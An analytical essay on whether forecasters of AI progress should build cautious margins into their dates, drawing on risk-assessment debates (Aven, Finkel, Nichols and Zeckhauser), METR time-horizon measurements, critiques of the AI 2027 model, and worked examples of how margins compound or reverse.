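In *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments* (2016), the risk researcher Terje Aven argues that assessors should avoid the common practice of replacing uncertain quantities with values that imply more risk. He says they should give their best judgements, test how much the result depends on the inputs, and say how strong the knowledge behind it is. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should not publish a date earlier than their best estimate, even if they already know that predicting too late a date would be the worse error.

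Aven acknowledges that the practice has a use. If a plan meets its safety target even with pessimistic values, it very probably meets the target in reality. A security team whose safeguards will be ready in a year doesn't need to settle whether AI will arrive in two years or six. But if the plan misses the target with those values, the team can't tell whether the plan is inadequate or the values were too pessimistic.

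Building caution into the forecast can also lead users to guard against the same error twice. Suppose a forecaster moves every date two years earlier to protect security teams. A team that then uses the 10th percentile adds a second margin against being late, and in the example it would need to be ready in about two months. The government would open its retraining centres two years sooner and probably pay $180 million to keep them idle.

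Regulators argued over safety margins long before AI forecasters did. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US government's 1990 Regulatory Program objected to margins of safety inside risk assessments. It argued that the size of a margin was a value judgement for the officials who manage risks, and that analysts shouldn't conceal it in a scientific estimate. Finkel (1994) disagreed in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, arguing that default assumptions should be protective as well as plausible. The National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* replied with a case for central estimates and the best available science.

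If caution is left to the person making the decision, they may not have the information to apply it. Nobody can work out a 10th percentile from a median alone, and a reader may plan around the median because it is the only date available. The forecaster often doesn't know who will use the forecast or how an error would harm them. That is a good reason to publish several percentiles rather than move the date, because a forecaster who doesn't know the harm from each kind of error can't know which direction is safe.

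It is also hard to keep the assessment free of value judgements, as a National Research Council committee recognised in 1983 (National Academies). The committee allowed that the most conservative assumption might be appropriate where science gave no basis for choosing. Many philosophers and statisticians go further, holding that risk assessors have a moral duty to consider the consequences of error when they choose a parameter or a model. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) replies that this argument treats risk assessment as a series of hypothesis tests, which is a poor account of how assessors work and of how they should work.

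AI forecasters face such choices when they decide whether the growth of time horizons is exponential or superexponential, since the data don't settle it. They can publish a date for each, or give each a weight, instead of acting as if one were true. The weights are still judgements, but they are about what is likely, so the forecaster can make them without knowing how much an error would hurt anyone.

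Aven's approach therefore seems better for a forecast with many unknown readers. Building in caution is easier to defend when an analyst works for one team and knows how forecast errors would affect it, provided the analyst also shows the unadjusted figures.

### When the forecaster's reputation is at stake

Errors also damage a forecaster's credibility. Suppose each year that a date is too early does three times as much damage as each year that it is too late. To protect their reputation, the forecaster should publish the 75th percentile. In the example this is about eight years from now, two years after the median and almost six years after the security team's date.

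The best evidence that reputation affects forecasts comes from climate science. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err toward less alarming predictions. Scientists seem to be particularly afraid of predicting a disaster that doesn't happen. A general fear of being wrong wouldn't explain the tendency, because it would discourage predictions that are too low as much as those that are too high.

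In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, a hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did open over the Arctic.

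Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the published reports. He linked this to the fear of crying wolf. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the reports, also thought they underplayed the extreme possibilities, partly because industry had attacked a lead author of the 1995 report. These are two scientists' recollections, but Brysse and colleagues think that science's ordinary habits of restraint also lead to milder estimates. Even a forecaster who never thinks about reputation may prefer the milder figure.

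Forecasters may also have an incentive to hide their margins. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (De Witte, 2019) describes a survey of Americans in which people trusted climate predictions more when scientists were specific about the uncertainty, but trust fell when scientists acknowledged that other unknown factors could matter. A forecaster who openly adds a margin for unknown errors is making that kind of acknowledgment, so one who wants to be believed could include the margin in the forecast date without mentioning it.

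For AI, the evidence about motives is mostly anecdotal. Kokotajlo gave caution as a reason for the extra year, which doesn't show a concern for reputation. Ord does discuss reputation, warning that if a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. Ord recommends publishing a broad distribution rather than a later date.

A participant in a December 2025 online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled a private 2018 talk by people close to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. Their motive was strategic rather than reputational, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important to get involved in without also seeing the danger. Another participant raised and rejected the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held back a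 report on fast AI progress until ChatGPT made its conclusions respectable. An engineer on the project said the basic model had existed since December 2021 and the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out.

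## Tracing a margin through the model to its effect on the answer

A forecaster who knows which error to guard against still has to check that a margin changes the date as intended, because the effect of a margin on an input depends on the rest of the model. Some large margins delay the date by only a few months, and some that look cautious bring it forward. The forecaster can check this directly by running the model with and without the margin and comparing the dates. For simple models, a few lines of arithmetic give the same answer and also show why the date changes.

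### What a factor of ten costs

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, multiplying the requirement by *k* delays the date by log₂(*k*) doubling times, which is how long the quantity takes to grow *k*-fold. A factor of two adds one doubling time, and a factor of ten adds about 3.3.

| Margin on the requirement | Extra doublings | Delay if doubling takes 7 months | Delay if doubling takes 4 months |
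|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.3 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2x | 1 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10x | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 100x | 6.6 | 47 months | 27 months |

A tenfold margin delays the forecast by only about a year at recent growth rates. Conversely, under steady growth, adding a year to the date has the same effect as making the required time horizon eight times longer if horizons double every four months, or about 3.3 times longer if they double every seven.

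Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's time horizon paper, has listed several ways in which a horizon could be off by some factor. When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, and the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher. That choice changes the date at which AIs reach a given horizon by a month or two. On visual computer tasks, AI horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the AIs perceive the screen poorly. If both kinds of horizon grow at the same rate, visual computer use is about two years behind software with a four-month doubling time, and three to four years behind with a seven-month one.

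Kwa also doubts that anyone knows what a very long horizon would mean. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so performance on them doesn't show which is true. A forecaster who worries about this might require a horizon ten times longer before counting an AI as an Automated Coder. How much protection that gives depends on the shape of the growth curve.

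### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* gave roughly 40% of the weight in one version of their model to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The horizon, measured at 80% reliability, started at 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

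As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total stays below 45 months however long the horizon is. That limit is ten times the length of the first doubling.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work and Lifland chose ten years. At 167 working hours a month, 1.5 months is ten doublings from 15 minutes. The table gives the time to reach each requirement, without the speedup the model adds for AI's help with research.

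| Required horizon | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45.0 months | 36.1 months | 29.3 months |
| 15 months | 13.3 | 59.9 months | 44.6 months | 33.9 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73.4 months | 51.0 months | 36.9 months |
| Any length at all | No limit | Never | 90 months | 45 months |

A tenfold margin on Jurkovic's requirement adds 15 months under plain exponential growth, but less than five if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With the same 10% shortening, even the 80-fold gap between the two forecasters' requirements adds less than eight months. Reducing the shortening to 5% delays meeting Lifland's requirement by 14 months, about three times the delay from the tenfold margin on Jurkovic's at 10%.

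This was one of the main objections of titotal, a computational physicist. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite at a date that depends on the length of the first doubling and the rate of shortening, but not on the starting horizon or the requirement. A Reddit user tested this by shortening the starting horizon in the forecasters' code by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because most simulated runs used other curves. With the point estimates in the table, this change would add more than 13 years under plain exponential growth and about 15 months with the shortening doublings.

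As titotal acknowledged, a curve that becomes infinite can still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, and the forecasters only needed it to hold until it reached their requirement. The more serious complaint was that the original model used a fixed 10%, although this was one of its most influential numbers. Lifland's later version gave it a range.

In reply, Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally allow for several. But he defended the general idea that doublings get easier, at least for very long tasks, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten. titotal had argued that doublings get harder for AI, because there are plenty of tutorials and worked examples for short tasks and very few for long ones. An amateur might manage a week-long job by following instructions, while a year-long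 one takes real experience. The 10% figure is a strong claim, since it implies that the step from one month to two takes only about 60% as long as the step from one day to two.

Past data can't settle the argument. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland found titotal's alternative curve less plausible, which is a judgement about how AI progresses rather than about fit. Lifland also said that readers who are very confident that horizon growth doesn't speed up in this way should consider a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, though still more than 10% likely if they accept the rest of the model.

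The AI Futures Model, which replaced this one, is just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. Kwa says that changing one parameter of the same kind can move its Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2050. A tenfold margin on the horizon moves the date by two years at most, even with steady seven-month doublings. To protect against being wrong about the curve, a forecaster needs to put the margin on that parameter or use more than one curve.

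A sensitivity test can also miss a problem if all the values it tries fall on the same side of a threshold. In another version of the *AI 2027* model, the forecasters assumed that scores on RE-Bench would level off at 2.0. They tried ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 and reported that the forecast hardly changed. But AI only had to score 1.5, their estimate for the best human, so every ceiling they tried was above the target. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5. Lifland thought it reasonable to put the ceiling wherever the best achievable score seemed to be, and 1.4 may well be too low. Even so, the range they tested could not show that the forecast depends on the ceiling being above 1.5.

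### Corrections that speed up a trend

Some margins move the date in the opposite direction from the one the forecaster expects. The AI Futures Project's simple uplift model is a good place to see this because it has only three inputs: today's coding uplift, the uplift of an Automated Coder, and the doubling time of AI's contribution, which is uplift minus one. The waiting time is

doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

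With Kokotajlo's values of 2x uplift today, 20x for an Automated Coder and five months per doubling, the wait is about 21 months. The log₂(*k*) rule applies here to uplift minus one, so when uplift is close to 1x, small changes in it have a large effect on the wait. Kokotajlo considered 1.04x roughly the lowest believable figure for today. Using 1.04x instead of 2x cuts the uplift by less than half but adds 23 months to the wait.

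A forecaster might get the doubling time from surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, rose twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. For simplicity, these figures leave out the project's correction for an unusually strong model.

Employees probably overstate how much AI helps them, so a cautious forecaster will want to lower their estimates. The effect on the forecast depends on which estimates the forecaster lowers and how.

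| Correction | Earlier uplift | Later uplift | Doubling time | Wait from later survey to 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Halve AI's contribution in both | 1.125x | 2.5x | 2.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Halve it in the later survey only | 1.25x | 2.5x | 2.7 months | 9.9 months |
| Halve it in the earlier survey only | 1.125x | 4x | 1.5 months | 4.1 months |
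| Subtract 0.1x from both | 1.15x | 3.9x | 1.6 months | 4.4 months |

Halving both contributions doesn't change the growth rate, but AI then needs one more doubling to reach the Automated Coder. Halving only the earlier contribution makes the Automated Coder arrive sooner. A forecaster could easily do this in good faith, for example after learning that the first survey had asked a leading question.

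Subtracting the same amount from both answers also brings the date forward, because it takes a larger share from the earlier one. The 0.1x is 40% of AI's contribution in the earlier survey and about 3% in the later one. A correction slows the estimated trend only if it takes a larger share from the later figure. Such a correction would be right if employees had become more prone to exaggerate as AI improved, but general doubt about surveys isn't evidence of that.

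### Counting AI's help twice

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model treated the current pace of progress as the pace humans would have managed without AI. This made its forecast too early, although many people would call the approximation conservative because it seems to give AI less credit.

The reason is that the model used the current pace of effective compute and time horizon growth to calibrate how much effective compute each further doubling of the horizon would take. Say effective compute would double four times a year without AI's help but really doubles five times, and time horizons double three times a year. Reaching an Automated Coder takes 12 more doublings of the horizon.

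- In reality, five doublings of effective compute go with three of the horizon, so 12 more doublings of the horizon take 20 of effective compute. At five a year, that is four years.
- Under the approximation, four doublings of effective compute appear to be enough for three of the horizon, so the model asks for only 16. The simulation then includes AI's help and runs at five a year, which gives 3.2 years.

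The forecast comes out nearly ten months early because the observed horizon trend already includes AI's help and the simulation adds it again. The method ignores AI's help when interpreting the past trend but counts it when projecting the future. If the simulation had also left it out, it would have needed 16 doublings at four a year and given the correct four years. The inconsistency was harmless while AI contributed almost nothing to research, but the error grew as AI contributed more, which is why the method was replaced.

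### Overestimating training compute

A similar problem affects estimates of algorithmic progress, the part of the growth in effective compute that comes from better training methods rather than more computing power. An outsider can estimate a new model's effective compute from its performance, but companies usually keep the training compute secret, so the outsider has to guess it. The higher the guess, the less of the performance the outsider can attribute to better methods.

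An error in one input can grow or shrink by the time it reaches another. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In the discussion of this disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models and worked through what a figure about four times lower would imply. Nesov's estimate of the hardware only halved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, because the lower figure also suggested that Anthropic had used a slower number format.

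The effect of a fourfold overestimate on the trend depends on which models were overestimated. If outsiders overestimated every model by a factor of four, their estimate of growth would still be right. If they overestimated only this year's model and were right about last year's, they would underestimate the year's algorithmic progress by a factor of four.

For example, suppose this year's model performs as though it had 30 times the effective compute of last year's. Outsiders who think training compute grew tenfold will conclude that methods became three times as efficient. If training compute really grew only 2.5-fold, methods became 12 times as efficient.

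Past growth in effective compute is thirtyfold either way, so a forecaster who simply extends it gets the same date. The split between training compute and methods matters when the forecaster expects the two to grow differently in future. If money and electricity run short and training compute only doubles each year from now on, while methods keep improving as before, effective compute grows sixfold a year on the outsiders' figures and 24-fold on the corrected ones. A system that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute then arrives in 3.9 years at the first rate and 2.2 years at the second.

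The real difference would probably be smaller, since finding better methods takes experiments, which also need computing power. But a generous guess at training compute, which might look like a safe upper bound, generally makes this type of forecast later. It also hides how much of the progress comes from research, the part that AI can speed up most directly.

The same guess can undermine a safety limit. backslashN worried about international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If negotiators believe training a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, they may set the limit at 10²⁶ and think they have a threefold margin. If it actually takes a quarter of that, a developer can train the model without reaching the limit. Nesov was less worried because Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations and the most dangerous abilities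 may need models of that size.

Leaving computing power out of an estimate has the opposite effect from overestimating it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's reply, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this added computing power brings AI's share below half.

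Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental compute to the power of 0.45. If progress doubled entirely because of labour, effective labour must have grown about 3.5-fold. If experimental compute also doubled, labour only had to double. A forecaster who accepts this correction should expect AI to speed up research less from now on and move the date later. Outsiders will find the argument hard to settle, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

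### When better scores shorten the horizon

METR's own measurements have also produced reversals. The S-shaped curve for each AI has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the steepness. Until March 2026, METR's calculation penalized steep curves. Statisticians often use such penalties as a precaution against reading too much into limited data.

The penalty raised the 50% horizon for strong AIs. These AIs succeed on most of METR's tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of the curve, where success is likely. Flattening a curve through those points makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Weak AIs fail most of the tasks, so flattening their curves makes them cross 50% at a shorter task length. The precaution therefore made old models look worse and new models look better, which exaggerated the growth in horizons. METR described the penalty as a mistake and removed it, which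 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In the same March 2026 note, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Improving the scores this way lowered the AI's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply and crossed 50% earlier. By the same reasoning, a strict grader who marks doubtful answers on easy tasks as failures may lengthen the 50% horizon.

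The 80% horizon moved the other way, almost doubling to over two hours. METR found the same pattern with other reasonable curves, which lower the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If horizons double every four months, a 35% cut to the 50% horizon moves a forecast date based on it two or three months later. Doubling the 80% horizon moves a date based on that horizon four months earlier. These estimates ignore any change in the trend itself. Whether one of these curves is conservative therefore depends on which horizon the forecast uses.

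METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of this. It has only about 230 tasks, and choosing different ones could often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

### Reversals in nuclear safety and earthquake engineering

Nuclear engineers have found that a pessimistic estimate of everyday risk can make a temporary danger look small. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) describes a plant with two independent safety systems, where an accident happens only if both fail when needed. A best estimate gives each system a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, while a cautious analyst assumes one in 100.

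When both systems are running, the chance that both fail is one in a million on the best estimate and one in 10,000 on the cautious one. When engineers switch one off for maintenance, the chance of failure rises to one in 1,000 on the best estimate and one in 100 on the cautious one. Maintenance therefore makes the plant 1,000 times as dangerous on the best estimate but only 100 times as dangerous on the cautious one, even though the cautious figures are higher in both cases.

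If maintenance takes 12 hours a year, it accounts for 12% of the annual risk under the cautious analyst's estimates and 58% under the best estimates. If it takes four days a year, it accounts for 53% and 92%.

The cautious numbers still suit the use Aven allows, checking that the total risk is below a limit. But if the plant's managers are deciding whether to pay for shorter maintenance, the same numbers make it look much less worthwhile than it is. As with the uplift surveys, the error comes from applying a margin to figures and then taking their ratio.

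Extra strength in a beam is normally the safe choice, but it can be dangerous in an earthquake. Engineers want the beams to bend before the columns do, because a beam absorbs energy as it bends and usually still holds up its floor, while a failed column can bring down the storeys above.

Suppose the columns at a joint can withstand a load of 120 units and the beams 100. In a severe earthquake the beams bend at 100, which limits the load on the columns. If a builder uses beams 30% stronger than the design calls for, they withstand 130, and the columns fail first. American rules for concrete frames in earthquake zones therefore require the columns at a joint to be at least 20% stronger than the beams. The standard for the reinforcing steel also limits how far its actual strength may exceed its rated strength.

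Two-stage AI forecasts can shift a danger in much the same way. Suppose a forecaster expects an Automated Coder in 2029 and superintelligence in 2031, then decides to be careful and demands more of an AI before calling it an Automated Coder. This margin makes the first date look more modest by moving it to 2030, but the stricter definition doesn't delay superintelligence. A government that planned to start preparing when the Automated Coder arrived now has one year instead of two.

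### Random errors that strengthen a result

Epidemiologists often treat random error as if it were a built-in margin. Suppose a study sometimes misrecords whether people were exposed to a chemical, and these mistakes are equally common among the sick and the healthy. Many researchers assume that the study can then only understate the chemical's effect, which makes a positive result seem more convincing.

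Suppose a disease affects 20% of exposed people and 10% of unexposed people, so exposure doubles the risk. A study has 1,000 people in each group but misclassifies a fifth of each group as belonging to the other. The recorded rates are then 18% and 12%, and exposure seems to raise the risk by only 50%.

With three levels of exposure, this can fail. Suppose the disease affects 10% of people with no exposure, 10% with low exposure and 40% with high exposure, again with 1,000 people at each level. If the study records a quarter of the highly exposed people as having low exposure, the low group now contains 1,250 people, of whom 200 are sick. Its rate is 16%, so low exposure seems to raise the risk by 60% even though it has no effect.

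Epidemiologists know of other exceptions:

- Errors in exposure and illness may go together. People who remember every symptom may also remember every contact with a chemical, which creates a link where none exists.
- The rule describes the average over many studies. In a single study, chance can make the errors exaggerate the effect.
- If researchers also want to adjust for smoking but record it badly, they will remove only part of its influence, and the remainder can push the result either way.

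METR's task lengths contain a lot of random error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The factor is about four when nobody completed the task under timed conditions and a researcher had to estimate its length. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, just as the top scorers in a noisy exam are likely to have been lucky. An AI that succeeds on those tasks would then get credit for longer tasks than it actually completed.

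METR's rough calculation suggests that removing this noise would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which counts every task above eight hours as exactly eight, lowers them by 10–15%. Because the error mostly affects the newest models, it may also have made recent growth look faster than it was. Kwa relays a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

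METR expects the noise to have the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, and thinks removing it might raise that figure by about 20%. A forecaster who cut every horizon by 30% to allow for noise would therefore be about right for the 50% horizon but would make the error in the 80% horizon larger. The AI Futures Project sets its time horizon requirement for an Automated Coder at 80% reliability.

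## Working out how several margins combine

Most forecasts contain more than one margin. A forecaster may choose a slow growth rate, raise the requirement and then add a year to the resulting date, and the combined margin can be extreme even if each step is reasonable. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes this problem in the regulation of cancer-causing chemicals. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

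Margins can also compound in an estimate of the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. Five margins of a factor of two each multiply the requirement by 32, which takes five more doublings of effective compute to reach. If effective compute doubles every four months, the forecast date moves 20 months later. The 20-month delay and the factor of 32 represent the same amount of caution, though the delay sounds much milder. To judge whether that is too much caution, the forecaster needs to know how likely the true requirement is to be that high.

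### The square-root rule

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows how to calculate how margins combine in a product of independent quantities. If an assessor uses a high percentile for each input, the result lies at a higher percentile than any of them. The gap depends on the number of inputs, the percentile chosen and how uncertain the inputs are relative to each other.

The calculation is short if every input is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and all the logarithms have the same standard deviation σ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

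1. The assessor sets each of *n* inputs *z* standard deviations above its median. This raises the sum of the logarithms by *n* × *z* × σ.
2. When the inputs are independent, some will turn out high and others low, so their errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is therefore √*n* × σ, which is less than *n* × σ.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the result is *z* × √*n* standard deviations above its median.

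The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Setting three inputs at that level puts the result 1.645 × √3 = 2.85 standard deviations above its median, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

| Inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Result if independent | Result if each pair has a correlation of 0.5 | Result if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0th percentile | 97.1th | 95th |
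| 3 | 99.8th | 97.8th | 95th |
| 5 | 99.99th | 98.3th | 95th |

An assessor who wants a one-in-20 chance of underestimating the risk, and applies that standard to each of five independent inputs, ends up with a chance of about one in 8,500. Setting each input at about its 77th percentile would give the intended 95th-percentile result. Margins on perfectly correlated inputs don't compound, because the inputs are all high or all low together, so their errors never cancel.

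One very uncertain input also limits the compounding, because the margins on the other inputs then hardly matter. If the first of three independent inputs has ten times the standard deviation of each of the other two (in logarithms), the result is at the 97.5th percentile instead of the 99.8th.

The same rule applies to sums of quantities that follow bell curves, such as the lengths of successive stages. A forecaster might add up cautious estimates of the time needed to reach the Automated Coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligence. These stages are probably correlated, since a shortage of chips would slow all three, so the total is less extreme than the figure in the independent column, though still more cautious than any of its parts.

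A percentile doesn't show how far off an estimate is, so Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also used the ratio of the assessor's estimate to the value the assessor was aiming for. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile three times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 27 times the median risk, but the true 95th percentile is 6.7 times the median, so the estimate is about four times the intended value. If each input's 95th percentile is 10% above its median, the estimate is still at the 99.8th percentile of the risk but is only 13% too high.

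Cullen applied both measures to simple products and to five published simulations. Caution compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others, so a long list of cautious inputs doesn't by itself show that an estimate is absurd.

In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued that following the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, would protect people far more than the agency had decided was necessary. The agency had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal after a clean-up, but it then issued guidance that combined several cautious assumptions. An AI forecaster can also end up with a larger margin than intended by choosing cautious inputs and then adding an extra year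 to the result.

### The case against cautious risk estimates

Nichols and Zeckhauser considered uneven margins a more serious problem than exaggeration. If every estimate were ten times too high, regulators could still tell which chemicals were most dangerous. But some estimates contain larger margins than others, so a less dangerous chemical can rank above a more dangerous one.

In their example, substance A is really twice as dangerous as substance B. Assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, so B appears to be two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators ban B and everyone switches to A, the risk doubles, even though every margin was meant to protect people.

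Margins easily become uneven, even when assessors follow the same rules. The EPA used results from the most sensitive animals tested, so testing a chemical on more species could only raise its estimated risk. Forecasters who always report the latest date from several AI models have the same problem, because adding a model can only move the date later.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also described a real case in which uneven margins could have affected a decision. In 1985 the EPA decided to cut lead in petrol, and critics objected that this might increase benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating in a straight line from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million to the public's exposure of a few parts per billion. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found near current exposures, and its estimate that the cut would prevent up to 5,000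 deaths a year covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing the two figures therefore made benzene look worse relative to lead than it was. The objection did not change the decision, because the benzene estimate was small and further analysis suggested that the cut would reduce benzene overall.

AI forecasters can put events in the wrong order by adding a margin to one date but not another. Suppose a model predicts that AI will be able to break into well-defended computer systems in 2027 and reliably repair their weaknesses in 2028. If a forecaster adds two years to the first date because it sounds alarming, and nothing to the second, the adjusted forecast puts the defence a year before the threat.

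As a remedy, Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed using expected values. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. This is almost twice the most likely figure but about a fifth of the cautious one. Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that the probabilities would often have to come from experts' judgement.

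### Finkel's reply

Finkel, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to critics of cautious assessments that they were confusing probability with magnitude. Multiplying cautious inputs together is very unlikely to give too low a result, but even an unlikely underestimate matters a great deal if the true risk could be enormous. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, a few very high readings pulled the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, up to about 10 picocuries per litre, although only about a fifth of the homes had more than that.

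Finkel went further in the 1994 defence of "plausible conservatism", pointing out that when a quantity is uncertain enough, its 95th percentile can fall below its mean. Each additional such input set at its 95th percentile then makes the estimate less cautious relative to the expected risk.

This reverses the usual concern about compounding, but only for very uncertain inputs. In the table below, a spread of 3 means the true value has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of the median. The inputs are lognormal and independent.

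| Spread of each input | One input's 95th percentile, relative to its mean | Product of five 95th percentiles, relative to the expected product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 times | 410 times |
| 10 | 3.1 times | 290 times |
| 30 | 0.8 times | 0.4 times |

The product of the five values is at the 99.99th percentile in every row, but in the last row it is less than half of the expected risk. The product falls below the expected risk only when the spread is more than about 27, and few inputs to AI forecasts are that uncertain. Even Epoch AI's very subjective human slowdown factor has a spread of only about five. Finkel's argument also doesn't affect the original factor of 32, because Nichols and Zeckhauser measured each margin from the expected value.

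Finkel also argued that critics had counted only the cautious assumptions. Assessments commonly ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. They also treated people as if they varied as little as laboratory animals bred to be uniform, although some people are much more vulnerable than others. Some cautious assumptions might only make up for these omissions.

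For about two dozen substances, researchers had reasonably good data on cancer in both animals and people. One group found that cautious estimates from the animal data agreed fairly well, on average, with the human results. This is some evidence that something offset the cautious steps, because the estimates should have been far too high if those steps had simply compounded. But the comparison covers few substances, and much of the human data came from small groups of relatively healthy workers, who may be less vulnerable than other people.

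Finkel accepted that uneven caution can distort comparisons, but pointed out that best estimates can also rank risks wrongly. One chemical may have the higher median and another the higher upper bound, so no single ranking is correct. In 1994 Finkel suggested keeping the level of caution explicit and roughly constant, and producing separate central estimates for ranking.

Both sides wanted assessors to report how likely different values were, instead of a single number. That would settle much of the argument about whether a particular estimate is too cautious. In one case, the EPA had cut its estimate of the cancer risk from the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of nine, but an uncertainty analysis showed that an estimate at the 95th percentile should have been 1.5 times the original figure.

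### Toxicology's factor of 100

The usual way to set a safe dose for chemicals that don't cause cancer is to take the highest dose with no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. In its modern form, the 100 combines a factor of ten for differences between animals and people with a factor of ten for differences among people. Many assessors assume that each factor is a worst case and that the product must be extremely cautious.

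In *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) traced the factor's history and found that its creators never intended this. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed it as an arbitrary figure. In 1957 an international committee called it an adequate margin and meant it also to cover the possibility that several food additives might make each other more harmful. Around 1980, toxicologists kept the factor at 100 but stopped counting mixtures among the things it covered, and assigned all of it to the two kinds of difference.

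Later researchers split each tenfold factor into two smaller ones, one for how the body handles a chemical and one for how it responds. The toxicologist who first proposed the split chose values that still multiplied to 100, partly to avoid reassessing every chemical, and described the tenfold factors as adequate rather than worst-case.

The square-root rule for compounding depends on how cautious the inputs are. If every input is set at its median, *z* is zero, so *z* × √*n* is also zero, however many inputs there are. Body size alone accounts for a factor of about four between rats and people and about seven between mice and people. These figures are roughly in the middle of the range for different chemicals, so a factor of ten leaves less room for an unusually toxic chemical than it seems to.

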